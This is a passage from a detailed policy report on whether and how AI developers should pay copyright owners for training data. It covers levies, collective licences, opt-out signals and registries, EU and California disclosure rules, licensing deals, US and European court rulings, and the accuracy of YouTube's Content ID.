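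Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (10 November 2026) develops the idea in more detail. Open Future, a European think tank, consulted Mistral and the German image-model company Black Forest Labs but says the proposal is its own. Companies would pay a percentage, not yet fixed, of their EU revenue from providing access to models trained on publicly available content, wherever they trained them. In return, copyright owners could no longer opt their publicly available works out of training. Research and open-source releases would be exempt until someone supplied the model commercially.

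Most of the fund would go to owners through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Owners could still keep their works out by putting them behind a paywall or other access control. This option suits a newspaper with subscribers much better than an illustrator who needs a public portfolio to find clients.

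Creative Commons, the organisation behind the widely used open licences, wants a levy that gives individuals no right to payment. The money would support a general fund for open information, according to *Key Issues* (2026), the organisation's submission to the Commission. The Commission consulted on AI and copyright from 29 September to 3 November 2026 (Commission announcement, *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*).

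Britain and the United States have voluntary licences for text. In April 2025 the UK's Copyright Licensing Agency, which publishers' and authors' organisations jointly direct, announced a licence for training generative models. The Guardian's *Collective licence to ensure UK authors get paid for works* (2025) reported that it should be available that summer. After the Parliament's vote in March 2026, Wolters Kluwer described it only as announced. The US Copyright Clearance Center (2026), which has licensed the copying of texts since 1978, was inviting publishers in March 2026 to join its licence for AI training.

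### Whether anyone could run such a scheme

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, has made the best-known case against collective licensing of training data. She set out her objections in a November conference talk, *Generative AI* (2025), and published an assessment of the idea's feasibility in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2026. Developers expect enormous profits from works they have mostly not paid for, and she says the owners who are suing them "have a point". Her objections are to how collective licensing would work in practice.

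A developer that trains on the public web would need permission from nearly everyone who has ever posted there, and ownership records for that material are incomplete. Even for a published book, the right to license AI training may belong to the publisher or to the author, depending on a contract they signed before either had thought about AI. Outside music, few collecting societies have the necessary infrastructure. Samuelson doubts that the Copyright Clearance Center and similar bodies hold enough rights to license on the scale that developers need. These bodies also lack the clean files that developers want along with legal permission, which is one reason developers go to publishers directly.

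She also expects side effects. Owners who set a common price might need an exemption from antitrust law. A mandatory fee could protect large AI companies, which can afford it, from new competitors. Developers could move their training to a country with no fee. She thinks the cost of running the system "would likely swamp payouts" because nobody knows how much each work contributes to a general-purpose model.

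American history partly supports her. When Google scanned millions of books without permission, authors and publishers negotiated a settlement that resembled an extended collective licence. Google could have sold access to every book whose owner had not opted out, paying $60 per book and passing 63% of the revenue to a registry for owners. The court refused to approve it. The US Copyright Office later proposed a collective licence for the same purpose, and most responses were negative.

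The law professor Matthew Sag reaches a similar conclusion based on how the technology works. He writes in a ProMarket essay that "licensing does not scale", because language models owe much of their ability to datasets of trillions of tokens (word fragments) gathered from the open web.

Supporters reply that collecting societies already do comparable work. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, call them "uniquely equipped" to help owners earn money from AI. The Copyright Clearance Center, which would benefit from such licensing, published the paper, but the record of music societies supports part of the claim. The MLC's licence, for example, covers songs whose owners never joined. The British agency's structure offers a way to avoid disputes over old contracts, because publishers and authors can agree on a standard split.

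Samuelson describes how a collecting society affected the outcome of American Geophysical Union v. Texaco. The court held that a company's scientists could not freely photocopy journal articles, because the availability of a workable licence from the Copyright Clearance Center weakened the excuse for copying without one. She adds that courts do not always reason this way, and that an owner's willingness to sell a licence does not by itself oblige anyone to buy it.

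The case for collective licensing is strongest for songs, books and journal articles, which have identifiable owners and established collecting societies. It is much weaker for forum posts, product reviews and holiday photographs, whose owners are harder to identify. A levy avoids much of this difficulty because a company can pay a percentage of its revenue without identifying any owners. Owners must still be identified when the money is distributed, unless it all goes to a fund like the one Creative Commons wants. In that case the levy is a tax that supports culture, and an individual author has no more claim on it than on any other subsidy.

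A levy also has to fall on something that the industry will keep selling. Samuelson recalls the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 US law that put a charge on digital audio tape equipment to compensate music owners for home copying. The computer industry had lobbied successfully to exclude hard drives. Listeners moved to computers and MP3 players, leaving the levy on a technology that few people used. Open Future's levy on access to models would face the same problem when companies build models into search engines, phones and office software that they don't sell as AI. Open Future lists how to count such access as an unsettled question.

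Even a scheme that worked smoothly might not protect creators' livelihoods. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, something like a stock-photo site, that sells two creators' work alongside images from an AI trained on it. If the platform pays nothing for training, it has to make sure the weaker creator still makes sales, or she will leave and take her data with her. If it shares its AI revenue equally between the two creators, she stays for that money. The platform can then raise the price of human work until she sells nothing.

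In an example calculated from their formulas, two creators have quality scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and the AI is worth nothing without the creators' work. With payment, the AI serves 90% of customers, the stronger creator keeps 10% and the weaker one has none. Both creators are still better off than without payment, but customers are worse off. The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data, so it applies to voluntary schemes and not to a compulsory licence, under which the developer would keep the data whatever happened to the creators' sales.

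## The case for source records, opt-outs and negotiated deals

A levy or a collective licence sets one price, or one formula, for millions of works. Supporters of negotiated deals think owners should set their own prices. A newspaper's daily reporting, a label's back catalogue and ten years of forum posts are worth very different amounts to a developer, and a committee has no good way to find out how much. On this view, the law should let owners refuse, because a seller who can't refuse has little to bargain with, and leave the terms of any deal to buyers and sellers. It should also make developers record what they train on, so that owners can tell whether anyone ignored a refusal.

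This approach has a practical advantage over payment by influence, because logging the works that enter a dataset doesn't require attribution scores. Venable likewise recommends, for music generally, capturing information as early as possible and passing it along instead of trying to reconstruct it after release.

### How an owner refuses

The directive behind the EU's opt-out, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2019), requires owners to reserve their rights "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The EU's Court of Justice is now considering how far the data mining exception reaches. In November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the Court, called the questions about training hypothetical in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* but still discussed them. His non-binding opinion found that training involves copying works, and that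 the three-step test does not call for a different reading of the exception. Owners depend more on the opt-out if the exception covers more training.

Most sites that opt out use robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages particular automated visitors, called crawlers, should avoid. If our songwriter has a website with a demo of the ballad, she can add a rule for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, and another for CCBot, which gathers pages for Common Crawl, a public web archive widely used in AI training. Each rule applies only to the crawler it names, so she has to know the name of every crawler she wants to exclude.

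Few sites have opt-out rules, and often the owner didn't write them. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Among sites that used crawler rules, 20% to 42%, depending on the country, named only one company's crawlers.

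Lawenda also worked out who had set each opt-out by comparing the files with templates from web platforms and hosting companies. Default settings accounted for 78% of Czech opt-outs and 71% of Slovak ones, but 15 to 20% in the other three countries. When a vendor switched the opt-out on by default, 60 to 95% of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when site owners had to switch it on themselves.

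These figures make the opt-out poor evidence of what owners want. A Czech shopkeeper may have refused AI training, or a German poet allowed it, without knowing it. The person who runs a website also often doesn't own the works on it. Large professional sites are much more likely to refuse. Lawenda cites an earlier audit of three training datasets, in which 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text had restrictive rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Developers are most likely to make offers to the same owners who are best placed to refuse training.

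*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the opt-out as a compromise that spares developers from negotiating for every item and leaves owners some control. Biga acknowledges that every rule on access to data benefits one side and disadvantages the other, and that an opt-out needs clear, standardised signals to work. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) reply that an opt-out treats silence as consent, whereas copyright normally requires a user to ask first. They work for Sony, whose music company is one of the three major labels. The British government backed an opt-out in December 2024 but later shelved the plan, after respondents objected that individual creators could not manage it across many platforms and copies, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed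 in new study*.

### Why refusals and labels get lost

The songwriter's robots.txt file covers only her own website. If a fan posts the ballad on another site, that site's file applies, and she can't edit it. The same goes for lyrics pages, video platforms and any dataset that already includes the song. To opt out every copy, she would have to find each one and persuade whoever controls the site to add the rule.

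She could attach the refusal to the recording instead. An audio file contains the encoded sound and a separate block of text called metadata, which holds the title, the names of the people involved and perhaps a note forbidding AI training. The sound plays without the metadata. When somebody converts the file to another format, or uploads it to a service that makes its own compressed copy, software decodes the sound and writes a new file, which lacks the metadata unless the software copies that too. A recording made from a loudspeaker doesn't include the original metadata, and neither does a screenshot of a picture.

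*Copyright & AI* (2026), an article on the technology industry blog Disruptive Competition Project, objects to tags in files because platforms routinely strip them, anyone can alter them, and they cannot reliably show who owns a work. The blog represents companies that would have to obey the tags, but rightsholders complain of much the same problems.

C2PA, an open standard, deals with the second objection. Its content credentials are signed records of where a picture or recording came from and how it was edited. The signing software computes a hash, a short number that changes if the file changes, and uses a secret key to sign the hash and the record together. Anyone can check whether the file and record still match the signature. A valid credential shows that the holder of a particular key vouched for the record and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the signer was truthful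 or owned the copyright. A missing credential shows nothing, because a copy that has lost its credential looks like a file that never had one.

Music also has a standard for an earlier stage, the recording session. Recording Information Notification (RIN), from the industry's standards body, DDEX, carries session details from the recording software to the companies that release the music. For our ballad, it could list the singer, the pianist and the producer, which would help a label credit and pay the right people years later. But taking part in a session doesn't make someone an owner, and the record can't show what an AI company did with the song afterwards. Venable judges that neither C2PA nor RIN solves AI attribution by itself.

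A fingerprint avoids the problem of lost metadata because software computes it from the work itself. A study for the European Commission, published in July 2026, found an EU registry of opt-outs based on fingerprints feasible. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the study recommended starting with a pilot of a central search tool, linked to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations. An owner would compute the work's International Standard Content Code and register it with a refusal. A developer would compute the same kind of code for each file it collected and look it up in the registry. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* points out that the refusal would apply even to copies the owner no longer controls, and that the owner could change it by updating one entry.

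This closely resembles Content ID, with a refusal in place of an advertising claim, and would share some of its weaknesses. The code can survive compression, cropping and small edits, but a code computed from the original recording would probably miss a fan's piano version of the ballad because it sounds different. That would leave the publisher's composition exposed even where the label's recording was safe. The registry would not decide who owns a work, so a mistaken or dishonest entry could block the use of somebody else's work. It also could not make developers use it. STM, an association of academic publishers, says in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the registry would be expensive and would leave open whether AI companies comply.

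Hutiri and colleagues cite research showing that crawlers comply less with stricter rules, and that some pose as bots that face fewer restrictions. Other researchers found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large public dataset of images and captions. An opt-out also comes too late for a model that has already trained on a work. If a developer then trains a second model on the first one's output, the second model learns from the work indirectly, even though the work isn't in its dataset.

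### Attaching a price

A refusal brings in no money, so publishers have also looked for a way to post terms. Version 1.0 of Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a protocol supported mainly by American online publishers and the companies that deliver their web pages, came out in December 2025. A line in robots.txt or in the website's response directs a crawler to a licence file, which sets out permitted uses, legal terms and payment. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes RSL's categories of use, which include search indexing, AI training and "ai-input", the use of a page as material for an AI system's answer. Our songwriter could allow search engines to index her lyrics, charge for training and refuse everything else.

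The licence file records the terms a site offers, but payment requires a developer to accept them. The file also doesn't prove that the site owns what it offers. A lyrics site could post a price for our ballad without the right to license it, much as the news channel claimed NASA's pictures.

Developers also face many incompatible ways to opt out. In a photographer's case against the dataset maker LAION, a German appeals court in Hamburg ruled that an opt-out counts as machine-readable only if machines can act on it in practice. That requires shared definitions, and as of December 2025 the internet standards group working on them had a draft that defined two terms, with no consensus on either. RSL, Cloudflare (a content-delivery company) and several other bodies have published their own vocabularies. The Wolters Kluwer piece, whose writer helped edit the draft, warns that without an open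 standard, intermediaries could end up charging for access to much of the open web.

The Commission has tried to draw up a list of opt-out methods that developers must honour. Participants disagreed at a workshop on 2 June 2026, and the Commission postponed the next workshop. In its article, the technology industry complains that the Commission excluded its trade associations, and says none of the seven methods under discussion is fit for purpose. Creative Commons agrees that there is no accepted standard and says developers do not respect the tools that already exist. It wants a standard and a registry.

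### What developers have to disclose

An owner who has refused permission still needs to know whether a developer used the work. The AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The detail required depends on where the data came from.

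A company must list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped itself, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A company must also name each publicly downloadable dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. For licensed material, it need only say whether it has signed commercial licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. It reports its total amount of audio in one of three bands, the highest of which is more than a million hours.

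A company does not have to list individual works, because the Commission regards that as more than a summary. If a developer scraped the ballad from the songwriter's own small website, that site would almost certainly fall outside the top 10% of domains. The Commission recommends that developers tell owners on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary. The Commission's AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an inadequate summary. It will not check whether a model was trained on a particular work.

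The list of public datasets may be the most useful entry in a source record for an individual copyright owner, because outsiders can search those datasets. The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a background paper for a hearing, mentions two search tools. The Atlantic's tool lets authors look for their titles in Books3, a collection of books used in AI training, and HaveIBeenTrained covers pictures in a LAION dataset. Both depend on researchers having access to the data.

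Compliance started slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes an exhaustive search that found five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered copyright compliance as well as safety.

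California passed AB 2013 in 2024. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the data includes copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed it. A songwriter can learn from this description that a model trained on copyrighted music, but not whether it trained on hers. Another California bill, AB 412, as introduced in 2025, would have required developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used and to answer owners who asked. These requirements are much closer to what a market in individual works would need.

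### What the deals pay, and to whom

Licensing has grown anyway, though Open Future notes that it is mostly between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders. In music, it has often followed a lawsuit. Universal settled with the AI music service Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license a new platform. In November, Warner settled with Suno and signed a licensing deal with it. Warner also reached a similar agreement with Udio, whose new service was due in 2026. Klay, another AI music company, has agreements with all three major labels and their publishing arms, covering both recordings and compositions, and says it trains only on licensed music.

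The announcements gave no royalty rates, so a singer whose label has signed cannot work out from them what her recording earned. Her share also depends on a contract that may predate generative AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* (2026), by two lawyers, advises artists to check their contracts for clauses that let a label or publisher license on their behalf, and to demand records good enough to audit. Artists with such clauses may find out about a licence only after it has been granted. Warner said that artists and songwriters would control whether their names, voices and compositions appear in new AI-generated music, which is a separate choice from whether their work is used for training.

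News companies have disclosed more about price. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Such deals can cover both archives for training and current articles that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question. Szpunar treats retrieval as an online use of press publications, which could strengthen European publishers' bargaining position if the Court agrees. Staff journalists usually don't own the copyright in their articles, so their employers can sign these deals without asking them.

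Book contracts vary more, and publishers have treated authors differently. In November 2024 HarperCollins asked some of its non-fiction authors to let an AI company train on their books for three years. It offered each author $2,500 per title, half of the $5,000 fee. Earlier that year Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced an AI agreement with Microsoft with an initial fee of more than $10 million. Some of its authors complained that nobody had told them or given them a chance to opt out. The HarperCollins offer comes closest to what supporters of negotiated deals have in mind, because authors knew the price and could decline, although the publisher had already settled that price. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books was compensation for past copying, not a licence fee.

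Stock-image platforms have millions of contributors and cannot bargain with each of them, so they pay by formula. Shutterstock sells AI developers datasets of its contributors' pictures, which reportedly brought in $104 million in 2023. Its Contributor Fund pays contributors a share of that money in proportion to how much of their material the datasets contain. If $1 million from the fund went to the contributors to a dataset of 10 million pictures, a photographer with 1,000 of them would get $100, whether or not the model learned anything useful from her work. Luo and colleagues base the revenue sharing in their model on the fund, which they compare to the pro rata system in music streaming. Contributors can opt out of future datasets.

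Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, partly on pictures from Adobe Stock, and paid contributors a first bonus in September 2023. It based the bonus on how many of a contributor's images it had accepted and how many licences those images had sold over the previous year. A photographer with a few bestsellers could therefore earn more than one with thousands of unsold pictures, although training might have used the larger collection more. Adobe did not let contributors withdraw their stock pictures from training.

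Neither formula fixes a price per picture, so contributors don't know how much they will earn until the payment arrives. If they think it is too low, they can remove their portfolios, but they then lose their ordinary sales too. Some other platforms don't pay users for training rights. Luo and colleagues cite Reddit and Meta as companies that require users to grant these rights in order to take part.

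## The case against requiring payment for training

Payment by influence, collective licences and negotiated deals all assume that developers owe something for training on a work. Many AI companies and some digital-rights groups disagree. They say training is a lawful use, and that a duty to pay would bring most creators very little money, favour the biggest companies and extend automated enforcement that already burdens lawful speech.

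### Learning as a lawful use

Copyright protects the way a work expresses something, but leaves ideas, styles and techniques free for anyone to use. A songwriter who listens to a thousand ballads before writing her own owes the other songwriters nothing, even if she could not have written hers without hearing theirs. On this view, a model does much the same when it learns which chords go with sad words. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) cites the music scholar Martin Scherzinger, who argued that music depends on borrowing and that treating its elements as exclusive property can inhibit the creativity copyright is meant to encourage.

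Training does involve copying whole works, which listening doesn't. Developers answer that nobody hears or reads those copies. When record companies sued Suno, it said its training data included essentially all the music files of reasonable quality on the open internet. It defended the copying "as part of a back-end technological process, invisible to the public" that leads to a new, non-infringing product. American courts had accepted similar arguments. They allowed a plagiarism detector to store students' essays, and after a judge rejected the Google Books settlement, they ruled that scanning the books to make them searchable was lawful.

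Those rulings applied fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. They tend to favor a "transformative" use, meaning one with a new purpose or character. Other countries have more specific rules. Japan's copyright act permits uses that do not involve enjoying the work's expression, although Stober and Dornis say lawyers still dispute how far this goes.

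### The American rulings

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies within days of each other. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training language models on books was highly transformative and a fair use. He compared the authors' worry about competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more writers. He also approved Anthropic's scanning of print books it had bought, often second-hand, but not its library of more than seven million pirated copies. Under this reasoning a developer needs a lawful copy but no licence, and that copy can be a used book, whose sale earns the author nothing. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

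In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but he thought the comparison with schoolchildren was poor because a single person can use a model to produce countless competing works. He expected training without permission to be unlawful in many cases because AI output could flood the market and lower demand for human work, a harm known as market dilution. The thirteen authors lost because they offered no meaningful evidence of dilution, and he said his ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

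In a May 2025 pre-publication report, which does not bind courts, the US Copyright Office concluded that some training would be fair use. It also concluded that commercial use of vast numbers of works to make competing content goes beyond fair use, especially when the developer obtained the works illegally. It recommended letting voluntary licensing develop before the government intervened.

The first appeals ruling came in a case about a much simpler system. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, adds headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law, to court opinions. The start-up Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from opinions. It trained the system on about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and several passages graded by how well they answered it. The memo writers had based many of the questions on headnotes,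 and the trial judge found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The finished product displayed only the opinions, which are in the public domain.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against Ross. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use because it served a highly similar purpose and Ross hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. On 2 December the court refused to rehear the case, and Ross's lawyers plan to go to the Supreme Court, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*.

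The ruling weakens the argument that copying is harmless when the public never sees the copies. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the third fair use factor favored Ross at trial because no headnotes appeared in its output, but Ross still lost because its product threatened Westlaw's business. The ruling's reach is less clear. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that Ross's AI was not generative, that headnotes involve little creativity, and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than chatbots do with the books in their training data. The difference in competition helps developers of generative models, but the difference in creativity helps their opponents, because the law protects novels and songs more strongly than legal summaries.

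Lawyers and advocates already disagree about the Third Circuit's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) was published by the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for doing "a disservice to fair use". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the court's reasoning to be tested almost immediately in pending AI cases.

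For now, an American developer's defence is strongest if it obtained the works lawfully, its model doesn't reproduce them, and its product doesn't replace them in the market. Music generators have the most trouble with the last condition.

### The European rulings

European courts have focused on whether a trained model contains copies of the works. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German collecting society, over nine songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The court held that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model, and that the data mining exception covers analysis but not this kind of storage. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the lyrics in the output. This first-instance ruling was open to appeal.

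A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about an image model. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, but had no evidence that the training happened in Britain and dropped its claim over the training, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge held that it was not, because it did not store Getty's pictures.

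Getty Images' case against Stability AI reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). If Getty wins, a model trained abroad without permission could count as an infringing copy in Britain (CMS, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Even then, Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the ruling to cover only the downloadable version of Stability's model, because the web version runs on servers outside the country. A developer could therefore avoid liability by keeping its model on foreign servers.

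Stober and Dornis argue that the EU's exception does not cover generative training. They say data mining finds patterns people can learn from, whereas a generative model is meant to produce things that resemble its training data. Szpunar's opinion in the Google case, by contrast, leaves the exception open to training. But Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that he still thought Google could be liable for responses from its Gemini model that infringe copyright. Opponents of training payments can accept that rule. They would say a developer should pay if its model reproduces the ballad, but not if the model only learned from it.

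### Thirteen dollars for ten novels

Even if the law could require payment, opponents think most people would receive almost nothing. Suppose an AI company with $10 billion in annual revenue pays 1.5% of it, the top of Mistral's suggested range, into a fund that divides the $150 million by amount of text. If the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a novelist with ten books of 100,000 words each supplied about 1.3 million of them and would get $13 for the year. After a collecting society's usual deduction of 10 to 15%, she would have $11 or $12. Someone who wrote 200 short product reviews would get about 27 cents, less than it would cost to check their identity.

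A higher rate would help, but it would have to be many times higher to matter to the reviewer. This arithmetic is why Samuelson predicted that running costs would far exceed the payouts.

The calculation undervalues novels because it treats every word as equally valuable, and developers do not. HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a title for three years, several hundred times what authors would get per book under this formula. The argument therefore works well against a scheme that tries to pay everyone who ever posted on the web, but poorly against one limited to books, recordings and news. A limited scheme, however, would leave out most of the people whose writing trained the model.

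### Who could afford to pay

Opponents also expect that requiring licences would favour large companies. A big developer can sign contracts with publishers and survive lawsuits, but a start-up may be unable to do either. Ross shut down in 2021, five years before the appeals court ruled, citing the cost of Thomson Reuters' lawsuit.

Thomson Reuters refused to license its headnotes to Ross and used them to train its own AI search tool, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*. Opponents of payment fear such refusals will become common, because a catalogue owner that also builds AI, or has a stake in a company that does, can refuse to license to competitors. Thomson Reuters replied that Ross could have built its product from the court opinions it already had, without copying anything from Westlaw. Most developers of music models don't have a similar supply of good recordings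 that nobody owns.

This objection applies mainly to negotiated deals. Under a levy, owners could not refuse a competitor access to their work, and a company with little revenue would owe little. In Senftleben's version, companies would owe nothing until a product reaches the public.

Ross also argued that its case affected the whole country. Its lawyer said at the Third Circuit (2026) hearing that the trial ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution". In a letter to the court, the company called fair use for training "paramount" to national security because the government relies heavily on AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). But companies that supply governments with other goods important to national security still pay for their materials.

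### What Content ID did to lawful speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, has made the most detailed argument that automated copyright enforcement harms speech. Its white paper on Content ID describes how the system replaces the legal test for fair use with its own rules. Fair use depends on why somebody used a clip, but matching software can detect only that they used it. The software can't distinguish a music critic who plays ten seconds of our ballad to discuss its chorus from somebody who uploads the ballad to avoid paying for it.

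When a video maker disputes a claim, the claimant has 30 days to respond. If the claimant upholds the claim, the video maker can appeal. The claimant must then either drop the claim or send a formal takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which removes the video and puts a copyright strike on the account. Three strikes within 90 days end the account and delete all its videos. A video maker with a strong case can therefore reasonably give up the advertising money from one video rather than risk the whole channel.

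Even specialists struggled with Content ID's dispute process. In 2020 New York University's law school posted a video of a panel on how experts judge whether songs are similar. The video included excerpts from the songs, and Content ID flagged it. The school's intellectual property experts were certain the video was lawful, but could not work out whether the school might lose its channel if it lost a dispute. The claims eventually disappeared without explanation.

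EFF also found that few people use the legal remedy, a counter-notice, which requires them to give their contact details and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. In 2017 YouTube received 2.5 million takedown notices covering seven million videos but only 150,000 counter-notices, two-thirds of which it rejected. EFF attributes the low number to fear, though it could also mean that most takedowns were justified. EFF's evidence of fear comes largely from interviews with three established YouTubers and their colleagues, who described cutting clips short and re-editing lawful videos until the claims stopped. These interviews illustrate how the system deters people but can't establish how common this is.

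Unlike Content ID, most proposals for paying for training do not check what people publish. A levy or a newspaper's deal with OpenAI would not block anyone's video. The danger is greater where a scheme makes claims on individual outputs. Under payment by influence, a film student who used an AI tool to write background music might lose some of her income because the system gave a high influence score to a song she had never heard. She would have even less chance of proving a mistake than a YouTuber does, since she could not check the claim by listening.

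EFF also warns that if the law required filters like Content ID, no rival could afford to match YouTube's system and payments, which would assure YouTube's dominance. A law that required AI companies to run attribution software could reduce competition among them in the same way.

### The replies

Supporters of payment answer the comparison with human learning by pointing to scale. A songwriter who studies our ballad might write a few dozen songs in her life, while a music generator can produce that many in minutes. Chhabria doubted that AI books would take many sales from famous authors, but thought they might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed or selling enough to keep writing. Opponents reply that copyright has never protected anyone from competition by new works that do not copy theirs. The two sides disagree about whether that rule still makes sense when competing works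 cost almost nothing to produce. Part of the disagreement is factual, and better evidence on sales could help settle it.

The growth of licensing weakens the claim that developers cannot get permission. Universal, Warner, News Corp and many others have signed deals. The effect of these deals in court is less clear. An owner can argue that free training deprives it of licence fees, but it loses those fees only if the law entitles it to charge for training, which is the question the court has to decide. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count such losses. Sag (2025) explains in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that the trial judge in Ross did count them, and criticises how little that judge said about why Ross differed from cases such as Google Books.

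The remaining reply is that payment would preserve the incentive to create. Copyright exists partly to make it worthwhile to write songs and books, and if AI output lowers writers' earnings, fewer people will write them. Developers would lose too, because they need new human work to train on. But paying for past training does not necessarily encourage new work. The novelist's $13 would not, and in Luo and colleagues' model, sharing AI revenue with creators can push human work out of the market faster.

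Some opponents of a training payment would instead support creators with public money, raised through general taxes or a tax on AI companies. Creative Commons wants a similar fund. A government can pay artists without attribution scores or ownership records, and it can support work that no developer wanted. In 2022 Ireland began a pilot that paid about 2,000 artists, chosen by lottery from eligible applicants, €325 a week. But such programmes depend on each year's budget and usually pay only artists in their own country. A songwriter in Nigeria whose ballad was used to train an American model would get nothing from Ireland's scheme, or from a US tax that paid only American artists.

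## How accurate automated copyright matching has been

YouTube's own figures show that uploaders dispute few Content ID claims, which makes the system look very accurate, but that they win most of the disputes they file. In 2025, uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of 2,502,941,368 claims, or 0.51%. They won 67% of those disputes and 75% of the appeals that followed, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. In the first half of 2021, the earliest period for which YouTube released figures, uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of 772 million claims and won 60% of the disputes.

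A low dispute rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because people who receive wrong claims may not notice them, mind them or feel safe challenging them. EFF thinks users are poorly placed to object, since they have little time or money to press YouTube for improvements and no comparable site to move to.

### What a challenge involves

Suppose a piano teacher uploads her own performance of a Bach prelude, and Content ID matches it to a record label's recording. The claim is wrong because Bach's music is out of copyright and the performance is hers. To contest it fully, she would go through the dispute, appeal and takedown stages described earlier, each of which has a deadline.

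1. After she files a dispute, the label has 30 days to answer. If it doesn't, the claim lapses.
2. After she appeals, the label has seven days (it was 30 until September 2022), and the claim again lapses if it doesn't act.
3. If the label sends a takedown request, it can ask for removal at once or seven days later. If it chooses the delay, she can avoid a strike by cancelling her appeal, which leaves the claim in place, or by deleting the video.
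4. After a removal she can send a counter-notification. If YouTube accepts it, the label has ten business days to show that it has started legal action, and otherwise YouTube restores the video.

The label that made the claim decides the first round, because YouTube does not mediate copyright disputes. The deadlines add up to about seven weeks, even if the teacher answers every message the same day. If the claim blocks her video, she may be able to skip the first stage, which cuts the wait to about three weeks.

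YouTube holds the advertising money during the dispute and appeal, then gives it to the winner, which protects the teacher's income if her video stays up. But a blocked video earns nothing in the meantime. This especially affects vertical videos between one and three minutes long, because YouTube blocks them while any claim is active, even if the copyright owner only wanted the advertising money.

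Most people who lose the first round stop there. YouTube's most detailed breakdown covers claims made in the second half of 2023:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes that uploaders lost | 1,405,147 |
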